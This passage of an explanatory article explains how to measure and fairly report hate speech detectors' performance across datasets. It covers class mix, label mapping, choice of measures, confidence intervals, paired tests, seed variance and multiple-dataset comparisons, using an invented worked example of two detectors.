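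Even 200 hateful posts give only a rough estimate of a detector's recall. If the detector finds half of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The Kenyan sample in the first study had 31 hateful tweets, for which the margin would be about 18 points.

A team can label fewer posts by sampling more heavily from those a detector scores highly and then weighting the results to match the platform. By the 2026 study's figures, annotators would need to label about 2,200 tweets from the top 3.2% of scores to find 100 hateful ones, and about 67,000 from the rest to find another 100. Measuring precision therefore takes fairly few labels, since it only requires labelling what the detector flags, but measuring recall still takes many because the team also has to find the hateful posts that the detector ranks low.

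## What a fair report of generalisation contains

Macro-F1 depends on the class mix and the cut-off, so a fair report has to include enough detail for readers to see what changed the score. In an invented example, developers test two detectors, P and Q, on three datasets not used in training: forum posts, tweets and news-site comments. P is the better detector, but Q has the higher mean macro-F1, 0.73 against 0.70, so a short paper would rank Q first.

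### A worked report

The false-alarm rate in this table is the share of non-hateful posts that a detector flags, which is 1 minus its recall on non-hateful posts.

| | Forum | Tweets | Comments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful / non-hateful posts | 500 / 500 | 600 / 400 | 150 / 1,350 | |
| Original labels counted as hateful | Hate | Hate, offensive | Hate | |
| P: hateful / non-hateful posts flagged | 240 / 10 | 240 / 8 | 72 / 27 | |
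| Q: hateful / non-hateful posts flagged | 375 / 100 | 450 / 80 | 111 / 270 | |
| P: recall on hateful / non-hateful | 0.48 / 0.98 | 0.40 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.98 | |
| Q: recall on hateful / non-hateful | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.80 | |
| P: macro-F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Q: macro-F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Macro-F1 of the better constant answer | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 | |
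| P: recall on hateful at 5% false alarms | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Q: recall on hateful at 5% false alarms | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| P: recall on hateful at 20% false alarms | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Q: recall on hateful at 20% false alarms | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The class counts show that at least half of the posts in Forum and Tweets are hateful, a higher share than on any ordinary platform. Q wrongly flags a fifth of non-hateful posts on every dataset. This lowers its score slightly on Forum and Tweets but a lot on Comments, where non-hateful posts outnumber hateful ones nine to one.

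The label mapping matters even more here. Of the 600 positive tweets, annotators labelled 200 hateful and 400 merely offensive. P flags 100 of the hateful tweets and 140 of the offensive ones, while Q flags 130 and 320. If offensive tweets counted as not hateful, macro-F1 on Tweets would be 0.64 for P and 0.49 for Q, and P would have the higher mean, 0.71 against 0.64. Bokaei and colleagues and Dang and colleagues use opposite mappings, but both state their mapping and report how much hate each test dataset contains, so readers can take the difference into account.

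The two recalls let readers tell a change in the detector's performance from a change in the test. Q's recalls are almost the same on Forum and Comments, so the fall in its macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.65 comes mainly from the change in the test. P's lower score on Tweets reflects a drop in recall from 0.48 to 0.40, because P finds half of the tweets originally labelled hateful but only 35% of those labelled offensive.

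Publishing the counts behind the recalls is better still. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper about language models that screen research papers, recommends publishing the full table of right and wrong answers for every model, dataset and prompt, so that others can calculate whichever measure they need. It also recommends reporting the number of invalid answers and the rule for scoring them, which matters for prompted hate speech detectors too.

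A fair report should compare high scores with those of a constant baseline. Q's F1 on the hateful class of Tweets is 0.80, the highest such score either detector gets, but flagging every tweet would give 0.75. The report should also state the exact formula, because a paper could call several different scores "F1". On Comments, Q's counts give 0.42 for F1 on the hateful class, 0.65 for the usual macro-F1, 0.69 for the version that averages precision and recall first, and 0.83 for weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by its size. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to plain accuracy, since both mostly reflect the largest class.

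Most of what remains unexplained is due to the cut-off. Both detectors use 0.5, but P was trained on a collection with 5% hateful posts and Q on one with 50%, so P gives lower scores and flags far fewer posts. If P's cut-off were lowered until it flagged 20% of non-hateful posts, as Q does, P would have a mean macro-F1 of 0.77 and beat Q on all three datasets.

The last four rows compare P and Q at equal false-alarm rates. P finds more hate than Q on every dataset, at both 5% and 20%. Recall at the default cut-offs can't show this, because Q finds more hate there but also raises more false alarms.

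Setting these matched cut-offs requires the test labels. Researchers can use the labels this way to compare how well two detectors rank posts, if they disclose this, but a platform without labels could not expect to hit exactly 5%. Researchers should also choose the rates before testing, since one detector can do better than the other at 5% and worse at 20%.

If a dataset records which groups are targeted, the report should also give the recalls for each group. Wang and Song point out that using the classifiers they tested to estimate how common each kind of hate is would underestimate misogyny, and the overall scores would not reveal the error. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) similarly argues for separate scores by class and language.

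### Precision on a real platform

Moderators want to know how many of the flagged posts will be hateful. Test datasets rarely answer that directly, but the two recalls and an estimate of the platform's prevalence do. If h is recall on hateful posts, n is recall on non-hateful posts and π is the platform's prevalence, then:

precision = πh ÷ [πh + (1 − π)(1 − n)]

If 1% of a platform's posts are hateful, 100,000 posts include 1,000 hateful ones. If P and Q had the same recalls as on Comments, P would flag 480 hateful posts and 1,980 harmless ones, a precision of 20%. Q would flag 740 hateful posts and 19,800 harmless ones, a precision of 3.6%. If both ran at a false-alarm rate of 5%, precision would be 10% for P and 8% for Q.

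These estimates assume that the recalls carry over to the platform, which a drop between datasets calls into question. Opitz suggests a variant that assumes less, which is to run the detector on the platform's posts and divide πh by the share it flags to get precision. On those estimates, P should flag about 2.5% of posts. If it flags 5% and still finds 48% of the hate, precision is about 10% instead of 20%.

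When hate is rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change projected precision a lot. P's 2% false-alarm rate on Comments comes from 27 posts out of 1,350, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 2.9%. At 1% prevalence, precision falls from 26% to 14% across that interval. A report should therefore give projected precision as a range.

### Choosing among the measures

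The table gives each detector's mean over the three datasets. *xList-Hate* reports the area under the ROC curve as AUC. The curve plots recall on hateful posts against the false-alarm rate over all cut-offs.

| Measure | P | Q | What it leaves out | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Performance at other cut-offs | One dataset, one rule for cut-offs |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.77 | Prevalence, so also precision; other cut-offs | Fixed cut-offs, datasets with different class mixes |
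| Matthews correlation | 0.51 | 0.49 | Performance at other cut-offs | One dataset with a realistic class mix |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.86 | Prevalence; the cut-off in actual use | Comparing rankings across datasets |
| Average precision | 0.82 | 0.74 | The cut-off in actual use | Review queues, on data with the platform's class mix |

Balanced accuracy corrects for class mix but not for P's strict cut-off, so it favours Q even more clearly than macro-F1 does. It is a reasonable choice if the cut-offs are fixed, for example because the detectors output only yes or no.

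The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the labels and the flags. It uses all four counts, and random flagging scores 0 on average. If TP and FP are the hateful and non-hateful posts flagged, and FN and TN are those let pass, it equals:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This metric still depends on prevalence. Q scores 0.55 on Forum and 0.37 on Comments, although its recalls are nearly identical on the two datasets, while P scores 0.53 and 0.56. Opitz also shows that an extra error can sometimes raise the score. The metric is a good check on whether a detector that finds a lot of hate does so by flagging everything, but it can't be used to compare results across datasets with different class mixes.

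The area under the ROC curve comes closest to measuring how well a detector separates hate from other speech, but it weights all false-alarm rates equally, including those above 50%, where no platform would operate. Two detectors with the same area can therefore have very different recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%, so a fair report also compares their recall at the same low rate.

Average precision emphasises the posts a detector ranks highest, where moderators would start reading. It needs a test set with realistic prevalence, and the estimate is imprecise when that set contains few hateful posts. Collot and colleagues note that summaries of the precision-recall curve can be very uncertain on small test sets, particularly at low recall.

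The intended use can also justify a less common measure, and is a much better reason for choosing one than the size of the classes. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested detectors on reader comments from German newspapers, where moderators read every comment anyway and mainly want to miss as little hate as possible. It therefore uses F2, which gives recall more weight than precision, and averages it with a rescaled Matthews correlation to offset the emphasis on recall.

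The study's printed formula for F2, though, mistakenly multiplies true positives by (1 + 2)², or 9, instead of 1 + 2², or 5. On Q's counts from Comments, the correct formula gives 0.57 and the printed one gives 0.70. The error may be only in the typesetting, but publishing the counts would let readers check.

### How precise is a recall?

The 95% confidence interval for a recall r measured on n hateful posts is roughly r ± 1.96 × √[r(1 − r) ÷ n]. At a 5% false-alarm rate, P finds 84 of the 150 hateful comments, so its recall is 0.56 ± 0.08, or 0.48 to 0.64. Halving that margin would take about 600 hateful comments.

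The simple formula fails for rates near 0 or 1. For a detector that found all 150 posts, it would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 0.975 to 1. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark that includes content moderation systems, reports Wilson intervals for most of the detection and false-alarm rates on its individual datasets.

Q finds 66 of the same 150 comments, so its interval is 0.36 to 0.52, which overlaps with P's. It would be a mistake to conclude that the two may be equally good. Both detectors judged the same posts, so posts that are easy or hard for both cancel out. Suppose that 56 comments are found by both, 28 only by P and 10 only by Q. The difference in recall is then 0.12, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.20. McNemar's test, which uses only the 38 comments on which the detectors disagree, gives a p-value of 0.005. (A p-value is the probability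 of a difference at least this large if the detectors were equally good.)

*DariMis* (2026), a study of misinformation in Dari, makes this mistake when it infers from overlapping intervals that its models' macro-F1 scores don't differ significantly. It is probably right that 1,393 test items are too few to establish a 2-point difference, but it should have checked this with a paired comparison.

When a measure such as macro-F1 has no simple formula for a confidence interval, researchers can use the paired bootstrap to estimate one for the difference between two detectors. A program draws posts from the test set at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It scores both detectors on that draw, records the difference and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

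This procedure treats every post as independent. If the 150 hateful comments came from 30 people who wrote five each, a detector that missed one of a person's comments would be more likely to miss the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between comments by the same person, the 150 comments would carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and P's interval would widen to 0.42 to 0.69. Drawing authors instead of posts, and keeping all of an author's posts together, accounts for this correlation. The same applies to edited versions of one text, as in DynaHate. *BELLS-O* widens its intervals for prompts that share a base text.

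### Training the detector again

Resampling the test set shows how much the score depends on which posts are in the set. The score also depends on the random seed used in training, which determines the order of the posts and some of the network's starting weights. Training again with another seed gives a slightly different detector.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition models, gives a rule of thumb for this. If each model was trained once, the difference between two models' scores has to exceed 2.77 times the standard deviation of the score across seeds. The figure is 1.96 × √2 because both scores vary. If the mean macro-F1 of P and of Q each had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, Q's lead of 2.7 points would be just below the threshold.

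The study estimated its own standard deviation from only six runs, and notes that the number of runs needed varies so much between settings that researchers have to estimate it for each one. For hate speech detectors, stability on one dataset is a poor guide to stability on others. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, trained each detector with four seeds. The spread in macro-F1 was 0.2 to 0.5 points on the training dataset but up to 2.4 points on other datasets, often more than the gap between methods.

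A report should give the mean and standard deviation over several runs for each test dataset, as Cheremetiev and colleagues do over five runs. Prompted models need repeated queries instead, although the variation may be small. When *BELLS-O* repeated its moderation tests five times, mostly with random sampling switched off, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 points.

### The number of datasets is the sample size

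More posts and more training runs make the results for Forum, Tweets and Comments more precise, but they add very little evidence for a claim about a fourth dataset. The sample size for that claim is the number of datasets, as Demšar (2006) explains in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, P's lead in recall on the three datasets is 0.19, 0.08 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.13. With only three datasets, the 95% interval for the mean runs from −0.01 to 0.27, and the interval for the lead on one further dataset runs from −0.15 to 0.41. Both calculations assume that leads follow a bell curve and that the three datasets are a random sample of those that matter, and three results are too few to confirm either assumption. Having ten times as many posts in each dataset would hardly narrow these intervals.

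Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two programs over several datasets. It ranks the differences between their scores by size, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of each program's wins and compares the totals. Large wins count more than small ones, but one extreme result can't dominate as it can in an average. The sign test is simpler but weaker, since it only counts wins.

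Neither test can reach significance with very few datasets. Even if one detector wins on all of them, the two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three datasets, 0.0625 with five and 0.03 with six. Demšar's table lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is slightly above 0.05.

Muhamad and Sari train a detector to place a hateful post near a written statement of what it implies. In eight cross-dataset comparisons with SharedCon, a strong earlier method, their detector wins five, loses two and ties one, with an average lead of 0.3 points. A Wilcoxon test on the printed scores, calculated for this report, gives a p-value of about 0.47. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the eight comparisons come from three datasets and two versions of BERT and so are not independent. Muhamad and Sari call the gains modest and inconsistent.

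Comparing many detectors needs still more datasets. Demšar suggests ranking them on each dataset and using the Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differ more than chance would allow. A follow-up test then gives how far apart two detectors' average ranks must be for the difference to be significant. For ten detectors on four datasets, that gap is about 6.8 ranks out of a possible 9, and the approximation behind that figure is meant for more than ten datasets.

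### Counting significant wins

Many papers test each dataset separately and count the significant wins. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show why this count is unreliable in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. They repeatedly simulated a comparison of two equally good programs on 100 independent datasets. In 96% of the simulations, at least one dataset showed a significant win.

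Holm's procedure is a recommended way to decide which wins to believe when classifiers are compared on several datasets. With 12 datasets, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 12, the next below 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on until one fails. In a test of sentiment classifiers trained on one of four kinds of product review and tested on another, one classifier had ten significant wins out of 12, and six remained after the correction. Those 12 results reuse the same four collections, as results from a grid of hate speech datasets do, and Holm's procedure allows for this overlap.

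Demšar objects to counting only significant wins. If one program beat another on all 1,000 datasets tested, nobody would attribute that to chance, even if no single win was significant. Dror and colleagues' own results partly support this. One grammar parser beat another significantly on only two of seven kinds of text, but a method that combines evidence from independent datasets estimated at least five true wins.

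The two papers mostly address different questions. Holm's procedure identifies which of the tested datasets a detector does better on, which helps someone whose platform resembles one of them. The Wilcoxon test concerns datasets in general, which is the kind of evidence required to claim that a detector "generalises better".

Effect sizes should accompany either test. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a hate speech study with about ten observations per comparison, reports them with confidence intervals because only large effects are likely to reach significance in such a small sample.

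### Averages, percentages and tuning

A fair report adds a column for the lowest score beside the mean, because the mean can hide a very low score on one dataset. A detector with a macro-F1 of 0.80 on four datasets and 0.35 on a fifth has the same mean, 0.71, as one that scores 0.71 on all five. Yuan and Rizoiu's pooled detector had the best average in their experiment but did worse on Waseem and Hovy's tweets than a program that flags nothing. Demšar warns that one excellent result can also make up for poor ones elsewhere.

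Relative gains can easily look impressive. On Comments, if macro-F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.56, it is correct to say that it rose by 6 points, that it rose by 12%, or that the detector's margin over the constant baseline of 0.47 roughly tripled. If a paper reports the gain in absolute points, along with both scores and the baseline, readers can work out the other two figures themselves.

A new method can also outscore a baseline because its developers tuned it more than they tuned the baseline. Suppose that settings make no real difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five attempts will then score about 1.2 points above average, and the best of 50 about 2.2 points above. Choosing settings on validation data instead of the test set removes most of this spurious gain, but an untuned baseline still lacks any real improvement that tuning would bring.

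Reports should state how many hyperparameter settings the researchers tried for each method, including the older ones. Muhamad and Sari say that they matched tuning budgets and used the same model, preprocessing and optimisation throughout. But they describe a search only for their own method, over five values of one hyperparameter.

### What papers actually report

Opitz's survey of SemEval competitions is the best evidence on how researchers justify their choice of measure. About three in four of the 42 papers gave no formula for their measure, and about as many gave no real argument for it. Going by the printed percentages, 11 papers argued for a measure, but six of those gave only a weak reason, typically that the classes were unequal in size.

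This matters most in competitions, where the measure decides who wins, but ordinary papers have the same habit. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* prints its formula for macro-F1, which most papers don't. It justifies the choice on the grounds that the largest class can dominate accuracy, but that reason would support balanced accuracy equally well.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) covers 24 papers on hate speech detectors that assign several labels at once, and finds that their measures vary considerably. Only 13 of the 28 datasets it examines come with both a named measure of annotator agreement and its value. Without these, readers can't judge how much of a detector's error comes from disagreement among annotators.

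Language-model research in general most often omits measures of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of a much narrower and newer literature, found that 12 of 27 papers reported neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. At least seven had changed the design, measure or cut-off after an evaluation. In one, redesigning the inputs several times raised a correlation from 0.58 to 0.80. Such changes may be real improvements, but a test set used to guide them is no longer held out.

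### The case for a single number

Long reports make detectors harder to rank. Collot and colleagues object that comparing programs on two numbers can be ambiguous, because one program may have higher recall on violations and another higher recall on everything else. This is a problem for competition organisers, who have to pick a winner, and for a developer with 50 versions of a detector, who can't study 50 tables.

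This is a good reason to name one main measure before testing and rank by it, but not to leave out the counts. The counts for P and Q on all three datasets come to 24 numbers, which can go in an appendix. Collot and colleagues themselves recommend inspecting the counts and each class's error rates alongside balanced accuracy.

A ranking can also exaggerate small differences. In the 2017 competition that Opitz re-examined, two teams tied for first place, but the paper from the team listed first has 555 citations and the other has 271. None of the next six teams' papers has more than 30, although the fifth-placed team had the highest accuracy and its recall varied less between classes than either winner's. Citations are a rough guide and the papers differ in other ways, but the order in the table seems to have mattered more than the scores justified. Opitz suggests naming several winners when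 there is no strong reason to prefer one measure over the others.

Sometimes neither detector is really better overall. Fortuna and colleagues stress that missed hate and wrongly removed posts cause different harms, and that both often fall on marginalised people. If P and Q were sold with their cut-offs fixed, Q would find more hate and P would remove fewer harmless posts. Which one a platform should buy would depend on how it weighs those harms, and a single ranking would hide that choice.
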